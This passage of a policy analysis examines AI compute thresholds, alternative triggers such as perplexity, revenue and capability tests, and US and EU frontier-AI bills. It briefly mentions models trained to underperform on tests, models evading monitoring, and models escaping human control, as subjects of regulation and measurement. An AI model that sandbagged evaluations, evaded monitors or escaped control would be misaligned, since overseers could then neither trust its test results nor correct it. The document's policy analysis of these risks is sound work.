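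The state laws require a transparency report for each new frontier model, so a company could release a more capable model below 10^26 without having to publish one. California's SB 53 might still cover some of these models, because it adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the compute of the original training run, whereas McCandlish was describing single runs.

### How the EU can change its figure

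The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technical progress, such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this by delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block by objecting within three months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the Act has no formula for automatic adjustment. It also cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

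It isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. If developers need less compute for the same ability, the threshold has to fall to keep covering models with that ability. But a lower threshold, like cheaper chips, brings in more small companies and academics, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler think the Act's mention of hardware may reflect a misunderstanding, because cheaper chips change who can afford a training run but not how dangerous the resulting model is. The Commission could cite hardware prices to justify weakening the rule or better algorithms to justify strengthening it.

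A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will, but can then argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Such exemptions can compensate for a threshold that is too low without changing it.

### Algorithmic efficiency

If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, from a starting value of *C*, the ability takes *C*/*r*^*t* after *t* years. With *r* = 3, an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^26/9, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, two years later.

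The best-documented estimate of the rate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (a factor of 2.8 a year), with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, performance that required 10^26 operations would require 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. At the ends of the interval, it would require 3.6 × 10^24 or 3.0 × 10^25.

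On the central estimate, a threshold of 10^26 in October 2023 would have had to fall to about 4.4 × 10^24 by October 2026 to cover models with the same abilities. The lower figure is less than half the EU's threshold.

Progress has probably sped up since Ho and colleagues' data ended. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses OpenAI's published measure of how well its models predict text to calculate that the models' error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More compute may explain part of the change, so the figure can't simply replace *r* in the formula. If *r* had risen to 10, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP would take only 10^24 two years later.

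### Computing after training

A model can also become more capable when it uses more compute for each answer, for example by working through a problem at length or trying several solutions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as one above it. But a model at GPT-4's level given 100,000 times the usual compute might not be able to use most of it.

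A regulator can't easily count the computing used to run a model toward a threshold, because it depends on the user. The same model may answer a homework question for one user and spend a week looking for security flaws for another. A threshold that included this computing would have to cover particular uses, which is closer to regulating customers than developers.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student". The student can come close to the teacher's ability while using less than 10^25 FLOP, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. Fenwick doubts that this would defeat the AI Act, which also lets regulators classify a model by its benchmark results and other indicators.

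An explanatory passage in the Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but a model trained on that data may still fall below the EU's threshold. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or piece of text. Training takes about six. If a teacher model with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens, that takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student model with 100 billion parameters on that text takes another 6 × 10^23. The total is about a quarter of the threshold, unless the rule also counts the compute used to train the teacher.

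### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers first pretrain a model to predict a very large amount of text, then improve it with further examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the compute used in pretraining, because the second stage usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the language models they knew of. They also worried that if the second stage counted, developers would have to recalculate the total after every small change.

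Advice to count only pretraining compute is out of date. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored almost the same on text prediction but 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The difference came from what OpenAI did after pretraining. A threshold that ignored post-training would give developers a reason to move more of their work there.

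Compute thresholds can also miss important changes that other companies make to a model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, but removing the safeguards from a model whose parameters anyone can download takes far less.

### Counting and reporting

There is no standard method for measuring training compute. Hooker argues that the existing rules leave out details, and that developers could exploit these gaps. Heim and Koessler think the exact method matters little while training runs are growing about fourfold a year, since a 20% disagreement would soon be irrelevant. But a disagreement of that size could determine whether a developer at 9 × 10^24 FLOP crosses a 10^25 threshold, and the method matters more if frontier runs stop growing.

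Outsiders usually have to estimate how much compute a developer used to train a model. *Data-Centric AI Governance*, a 2024 critique of compute thresholds, notes that most well-known commercial developers don't disclose this figure, and Ansari found that neither the EU nor the US had an independent technical way to verify what developers declared. Cloud billing records could help, but each provider sees only its own customers. In one dataset, software identified AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to hide its training. Spreading training over several sites would make such checks harder, and *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, considers this a growing problem for thresholds.

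### Hooker's critique and the first-filter defence

Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her evidence included small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama-3 8B, which easily outperformed Falcon 180B. Comparing the models by size somewhat overstates the point about compute. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters, but Meta trained its model on about four times as much text, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute. Hooker also argued that nobody can reliably predict which abilities appear at a given scale, so nobody can know where to set a threshold.

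Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. It correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with ability, which correlates with risk. If each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected the steps, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. They therefore want to use compute as a first filter. Developers of models above the threshold would have to give notice and test the models, and the safeguards they need would depend on the test results. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to identify the platforms that must assess their risks.

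Most of the later evidence favours Hooker on the science. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and thought improvements after pretraining were unlikely to let a model skip generations. But on Anthropic's measure, OpenAI's o1 scored higher than GPT-4.5, a later model with better pretraining. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best models' scores began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. McCandlish's disclosure is also hard to reconcile with the argument in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* that the frontier models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

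The idea of using compute as a first filter has held up better than the specific threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP may still use more than 10^25, and filing a notice takes a developer little effort. Later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, but they can't correct for a dangerous model it misses, because that model is never tested. A first filter should therefore be set low and carry light duties. Hyperdimensional is more sceptical of thresholds but reaches a compatible conclusion, accepting them for getting the leading developers to talk to the government but not for rules that impose real costs.

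Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically with the distribution of models released each year, combined with an index of several measures. Officials do not have to update a moving threshold, but it can move the wrong way. If one developer trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would rise to 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Every model below that would drop out, including any that are more capable than the models still covered.

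### Revenue, research spending, tests and designation

Each substitute for compute has a different weakness. The ratings below are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Measure | Accuracy | Cost to measure | Ease of gaming | Room for political manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Declining | Low | Moderate, mainly through misreporting | Low if fixed, higher if officials can change it |
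| Developer revenue | Poor for danger, good for ability to pay | Very low | Moderate | Low |
| Research spending | Fair for finding frontier developers | Moderate | High | Low to moderate |
| Capability tests | Potentially the best | High | High | Moderate to high |
| Official's designation | Depends on the official | Moderate | Low, except through lobbying | Very high |
| Perplexity | Good for pretraining only | Low | High | Moderate |

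Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply. State laws use it to identify large developers, which face heavier duties, and the Great American AI Act would exempt any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, according to FPF. The FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, also sorts developers by size. Revenue appears in audited accounts, so officials have little room to manipulate it. But a revenue threshold can miss a start-up that raises billions from investors and trains a dangerous model before it sells anything.

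A threshold based on research spending would catch that start-up. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that governments regulate the companies at the frontier instead of individual models, with research spending as a possible trigger. Such a trigger would also cover a company that gets better results from the same compute. But companies have some freedom in what they call research. When China offered tax cuts to firms whose research spending passed a threshold, relabelled expenses made up about a quarter of the research spending they reported, according to a 2021 study by Zhao Chen and colleagues. AI developers would instead have an incentive to label research as something else.

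Capability tests come closest to measuring danger, but a test may find no dangerous ability because it is a poor test. Small changes in a test's wording can alter a model's answers, and a developer might choose easy tests or train a model to underperform on them. Tests also come too late to govern how a developer secures the model during training. Whoever selects the tests has considerable power, especially if outsiders can't see them, as with the classified benchmark of Executive Order 14409.

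Heim and Koessler also considered "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. It would keep a fixed threshold from becoming outdated as algorithms improve, but researchers don't agree on how to calculate it, and regulators would need proprietary information to check it. Heim and Koessler recommended that companies use it internally and that governments not use it for now.

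An official can designate a model that falls below every numerical threshold. The AI Act lists criteria for this, including a model's size, abilities and data, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This power helps against distillation and other workarounds because it gives developers no fixed threshold to design around. It also lets a biased official target a disfavoured company or spare a friendly one. Published reasons and a right of appeal make targeting harder, but they do little to prevent favouritism, because a company that escapes designation has no reason to appeal.

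### The perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a threshold based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers would agree not to go below a given level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A model that always gives the correct next token a 25% probability has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss, for OpenAI's models. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

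OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the measure on 30 November, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

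Unlike training compute, perplexity falls when a developer finds a way to pretrain a better model with the same chips. This is an important advantage, and a commenter from the research group METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), preferred perplexity to compute for this reason.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss, partly because loss does not account for reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's measure of ability, against 149 for o3, so a falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first even though it was less capable.

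Kaplan also argued that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text terribly but could still be extremely capable. Compute is harder to game, since a developer has to either use less of it or lie about how much it used.

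Finally, Kaplan objects that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to make models act against human intentions. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures track the danger more directly, but they have the same difficulties as capability tests.

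In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on perplexity could slow AI progress. Among 19 reasoning models with public parameters, ability at a given perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, while the best such models improved by 13.3. If that held for the leading companies, the limit could slow progress by about half at most, and it might achieve less because companies would shift their effort to whatever it left out. Ivanov warns that the result may not transfer to closed models.

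Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses, including that companies are hard to compare. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, which its rivals can't use. An independent body could keep a secret set of fresh text and test every model on it, but the choice of text would affect which company reached the limit first. Larsen and colleagues concluded that a perplexity limit would be good but worse than other ways of slowing development, and that it could be part of a larger scheme.

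### Two-part tests and update clauses

A law that combines two measures can cover models flagged by both or by either. Suppose 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and each measure flags 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones, with independent errors. Requiring both flags would cover about 3 dangerous models and 4 harmless ones, while requiring only one would cover nearly all 5 dangerous models but also about 34 harmless ones.

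The state laws impose their heaviest duties only on developers above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. This protects universities and small companies as computing gets cheaper, but it misses efficient models below the compute threshold, even if their developers are rich. For a light duty such as notifying an agency, a rule that covers developers with either compute above a threshold or high research spending would miss fewer models. Requiring both conditions suits a licence, which would place a heavier burden on developers of harmless models.

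An update clause keeps a compute threshold current only if someone uses it. The Great American AI Act would require yearly recommendations on its definitions from 2028, but these would change nothing until an official or legislature adopted them. A law could instead lower the threshold by two-thirds each year unless the agency published reasons for choosing another figure, so the reductions would continue even if officials did nothing. If the compute needed for an ability fell tenfold a year, the threshold would be 11 times too high after two years, compared with 100 times for a fixed one. The schedule would also bring in more models every year, so heavy duties would soon provoke demands to repeal it.

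A schedule for changing the threshold cannot correct false reports, and a threshold low enough to catch every distilled model, or every small model that someone runs for a week, would cover much of the industry. Once a developer has crossed the threshold with one model, the law could apply to its most capable model, however much compute that model used. This would cover a company that moved to more efficient training after its first very large run, but it would miss a newcomer that had never crossed the threshold. That gap is the strongest reason to keep a power of designation despite the risk of abuse.

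## What legislatures kept, cut and postponed in AI safety bills

Once a bill sets a compute threshold, legislators must decide what a developer above it has to do. California's legislature first decided this in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047. Sponsors in other states and in Congress have since reused many of its provisions, so readers can compare the texts almost line by line.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

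Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

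Wiener had already softened the bill to get it passed. After Anthropic and others asked for changes, he dropped the proposed state regulator, the criminal penalties for lying to it, and the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm had occurred or become imminent. He also replaced the requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a requirement that they take "reasonable care."

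Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialized models proved just as dangerous. He also criticized it for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Newsom then convened a working group to design a better framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) in its analysis of SB 53, Wiener's second attempt. The committee's earlier analysis describes a July 2025 version of the bill that followed the group's advice by requiring annual third-party audits. That version also replaced developers' duty to maintain the ability to shut a model down with a duty only to describe that ability.

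Legislators had removed the audits from SB 53 by the time Newsom signed it in September 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that they weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the threshold. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition of "frontier model" to the legislature, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*.

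SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California Legislature. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers.

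The 37 to 0 Senate vote in the official record dates from when the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Assembly added the safety duties later, so the vote is poor evidence that those duties had unanimous support.

Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold and still does not cover small, specialized models. He may have accepted a crude threshold because the duties above it were light, which would fit the case for using compute as a first filter. Or the threshold may never have been his main concern. The bills differ much more in their penalties. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to $100 million for a first harmful violation and $300 million for a later one. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost.

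### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 had, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Its sponsors had already given up third-party audits and whistleblower protections. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to replace much of the text with language from SB 53. The amended law dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, but it kept New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

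| Feature | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | RAISE, as passed June 2025 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | Yearly | No | No | No |
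| Incident report | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if urgent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if urgent |
| Shutdown duty | Yes | No | No | No |
| Liability for unsafe release | Yes | Yes, through a ban | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois's legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, shortly before members of Congress released their own draft, and again used the 10^26 figure. The three state laws are closer to one decision that spread than to three independent ones, so they are weaker evidence that transparency is what legislatures will accept. New York's governor insisted on California's text partly so that developers would not face two different sets of rules, and companies had lobbied in both states.

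### Two federal bills in two months

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes duties much like California's, plus private auditors licensed by the government. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

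In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower but stricter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which dropped the June draft's sections on jobs, education and research. Nat Purser of the AI auditing organization AVERI, who had worried about the June draft, praised the new bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

| Feature | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
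|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Published framework | Yes | Yes, with minimum contents set by regulation |
| Outside audit | By a licensed private auditor | Yearly compliance audit, plus a licensed auditor for the largest developers |
| Incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if urgent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if urgent |
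| Shutdown | No | Emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce |
| Liability | Existing common-law claims remain, but licensed auditors are immune | General laws remain, and licensed auditors are immune except for wilful misconduct |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| Preemption | State laws aimed at AI model development, for three years | State rules on three subjects, with no end date |

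The federal penalties are much heavier than California's because they grow daily. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that went 100 days without publishing a framework could owe $100 million.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, places more duties on larger developers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years, must also publish a framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion, must also retain a licensed auditor.

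The framework and audit duties apply only to developers that exceed both the AI spending and revenue thresholds, so adding the spending test still leaves out developers with low revenue. A start-up that had spent $5 billion on AI and earned $40 million would be exempt, even if its model were the most capable in the world.

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run most of the system, could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Under the bill, this official must consider improvements in algorithms, although these are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If the Under Secretary concluded that the threshold was too high to cover some dangerous models, Congress would have to pass another law. The limit protects small companies from an overambitious regulator, but it would not stop an official from raising the thresholds until nearly everyone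 was exempt.

### Private auditors and 180-day clocks

The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of outside review. In the yearly compliance audit, a third party checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. A licensed auditor, called an independent verification organization, has the harder task of judging whether the framework is good enough to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

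That standard is vague, and two competent auditors could disagree about it. The bill relies on procedure to keep them honest. Applicants for an auditor's licence must show that they are independent of the AI industry and explain their methods, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an auditor whose methods become obsolete. At least every six months, the auditor reports to the government and the developer at the same time. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

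The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write three sets of regulations, covering what frameworks must contain, how auditors are licensed, and which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties. The agency must publish each proposal and take public comments. This process takes more than a year for many federal rules, so the agency could easily miss the deadlines. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for the office that would have licensed auditors. The FRONTIER Act authorizes no such sum, though it charges developers fees to cover registration costs.

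A missed deadline would delay some of the bill's duties but not others. The framework and compliance audit start a year after enactment whether or not the regulations are ready, because the bill lists what a framework must cover. Studies of implementation favour this kind of self-executing minimum. But the duty to retain a licensed auditor begins only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on work. An official who opposed the policy could block this duty by never issuing a licence. A fixed date after which very large developers had to use a qualified auditor, even if none had been licensed, would close this gap.

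State enforcement also depends partly on the Under Secretary. A state attorney general can sue under the FRONTIER Act after opting in to receive reports, but the opt-in is governed by federal regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. Without those regulations, a developer could argue in court that no state had validly opted in. If the US Attorney General sues over the same violations, any state case must pause until the federal one ends. The clause prevents duplicate cases, but a reluctant Justice Department could use it to delay a state's lawsuit by filing its own and pursuing it slowly.

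### Emergency orders

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models. The FRONTIER Act instead lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including a model that the developer uses only internally. The act defines this as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

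The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must publish a final order with written reasons. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.

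These expiry dates prevent a temporary halt from becoming permanent through inaction. The courts provide a weaker check. Except on constitutional grounds, they cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, so an official could stop a competitor of a favoured company for six weeks and then let the order lapse. The developer can ask for a hearing within the Commerce Department, where the Secretary has the burden of proof but also makes the decision. The official cannot repeat the order on the same facts, but a developer could still lose its lead over rivals in six weeks.

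The bill also makes these orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would be trying to prevent the kind of de facto licensing that the Commerce Department created with export controls in June 2026. Officials might still use another power by citing a different reason, such as foreign policy. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their real motive.

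Unlike the June draft, the FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. The draft's section covered only reports of violations of federal AI law, so it was narrower than the separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Leaving it out is still awkward, because the bill relies heavily on what companies tell their auditors and employees are often the only people who know that an auditor has been misled.

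### Preemption

Congress first tried to limit state AI laws without replacing them with a federal safety law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

Executive Order 14365 followed in December 2025. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. Under the order, states with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money. The government would still need a separate legal argument against each law, as it did in Colorado.

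The June draft proposed that states lose most of their power over AI development for three years in exchange for federal duties similar to their own. The law firm DLA Piper noted in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could have displaced all three state frontier laws. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

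The FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules for AI developers only on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, protect children, and apply general laws such as fraud law. But the preemption has no expiry date, so if a later administration neglected the federal duties, states could not restore their own rules without an act of Congress.

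The wording could also lead to lawsuits. The bill stops states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those three areas. Someone could argue that "new" spares existing laws, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Listing the displaced laws in the bill would settle the question more reliably than a summary.

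In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He was responding to a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Other federal proposals that year included an outline for a SAFE AI Act and a Senate draft reported in September. None had become law by early December.

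Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expected this to make a federal standard and tougher oversight more likely without ending the patchwork of state laws. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to the Targeted News Service. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will have to be reintroduced. Trump can still veto whatever Democrats pass, so they will need either his agreement or many Republican votes. Preemption is the obvious concession to offer him, since his administration has wanted it from the start.

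### Who asked for more time

Legislators in Europe and Colorado postponed duties that were more demanding than publishing a framework. Both postponements applied mainly to systems used in decisions about people, such as hiring, rather than to frontier models.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and BNP Paribas, asked the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start when the delayed standards were ready, with latest start dates of December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the Council made those the fixed start dates. This gave companies certainty, but also the maximum delay even if the standards were ready early. The postponement did not cover the duties for general-purpose models, which had already begun in August 2025.

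Colorado legislators postponed the state's 2024 Act after failing to rewrite it at the special session of August 2025. Business groups and Governor Polis wanted the rewrite, but technology companies and consumer groups could not agree on who should be liable when an automated decision went wrong. The delay did not lead to a compromise on the original law, and it gave opponents time to sue. Businesses are now seeking more time under the replacement law too, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

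Legislators can easily accept a postponement because it avoids a vote against the policy. For a policy designer, the reason for the delay matters more than its length. A delay can allow time to complete a missing standard if someone is assigned to finish it, but it does little to resolve a dispute over liability unless one side changes its position. SB 53's disclosure duties needed neither a technical standard nor a new regulator, and they began on schedule in January 2026.

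### California moves towards stricter rules

California's legislature returned to outside assessment in August 2026, when it approved SB 813, a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said the state had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so", MLex (2026) reported. By mid-September, Newsom had signed several bills on chatbots and independent audits, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

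On 7 December, the first day of the new session, California legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reported that Newsom and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supported new rules. The package would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026) and create criminal liability if a developer's model escapes human control.

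AB 1 would strengthen SB 53. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that reviewed SB 53 in 2025, introduced AB 1, and the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on both main bills, AB 1 would lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk, and place outside evaluators inside the largest developers. It also provides for emergency shutdown and a state centre for frontier AI preparedness.

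The proposed threshold would match the EU's and would probably cover many of the efficient models that fall below 10^26. An outdated threshold can still change when no agency has the power to amend it. California's Department of Technology could only make recommendations, but a legislator proposed a lower figure fifteen months after SB 53 passed. Congress might take much longer, because California's legislature is unusually active and has a strong interest in AI.

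Embedded evaluators could see problems that a yearly audit would miss, such as a dangerous test result that a developer never writes up. But they would also depend more on the developer's daily cooperation and might come to share its outlook. Bank supervisors face a similar risk when they spend years with the same institution.

SB 27, introduced by Senator Josh Becker, goes further by trying to control the pace of development. It would limit the share of computing power a developer can use for AI research and development, require minimum spending on safety, and delay the use of new models for AI research. The state could also limit how fast or how far capabilities advance, and it would adjust these limits over time. White reported in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the bill with Becker.

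Developers could evade a limit on research computing by relabelling their work, just as they could evade a threshold based on research spending. If officials could change the limits, they could correct mistakes, but they would also have great influence over which companies succeed. Mowshowitz supports SB 27 because he considers the danger urgent, though a year earlier his worries about poor implementation would have kept him from endorsing it.

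The July version of the FRONTIER Act would reserve disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for the federal government. Passing it would probably affect the two state bills differently. AB 1's evaluators and reporting duties are close to those subjects, but SB 27's limits on computing fall outside them, so they might survive. Preemption meant to replace moderate state rules with moderate federal ones could therefore leave some of the strictest state rules in place.

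### Robust, or merely cheap?

Every bill in the two tables kept the requirements to publish a safety framework and report incidents. One explanation is that these duties are robust, because legislators with different views of AI can accept them, they need little from an agency, and outsiders can use a published document even if officials ignore it. The other explanation is that they required little change from the industry. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies had promised to publish safety frameworks, so by the time SB 53 passed, many developers only had to keep doing what they had promised.

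For two provisions, one robust but costly and the other fragile but cheap, cost to industry predicts survival better than robustness does. The first is liability for harm. Courts apply it, so a hostile agency cannot disable it if injured people can sue. But it could cost a developer billions, and legislators in both California and New York removed their versions. The second is SB 53's requirement for confidential summaries of risks from internal use. The summaries cost a large developer little, but they are useful only if an official reads them and acts. The requirement survived in California, and the FRONTIER Act has a similar one.

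Whistleblower protection does not fit either explanation well. It places little burden on a company that treats its employees fairly, and it can work even if an agency is reluctant to enforce it, as long as workers can go to court. Yet while California kept it, it was cut from both New York's bill and the FRONTIER Act. Legislators may have left it out because existing laws or separate bills included some of the same protections, rather than because of strong opposition.

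Cost does not fully explain what happened to audits either. California's legislators dropped them in 2025, but they returned in both federal bills and, in a more intrusive form, in AB 1. Although audits had not become much cheaper in a year, models had become more capable, there had been more incidents, and some state and federal politicians had become more willing to impose costs on developers. Audits may also have become easier to support as more organizations offered to do them.

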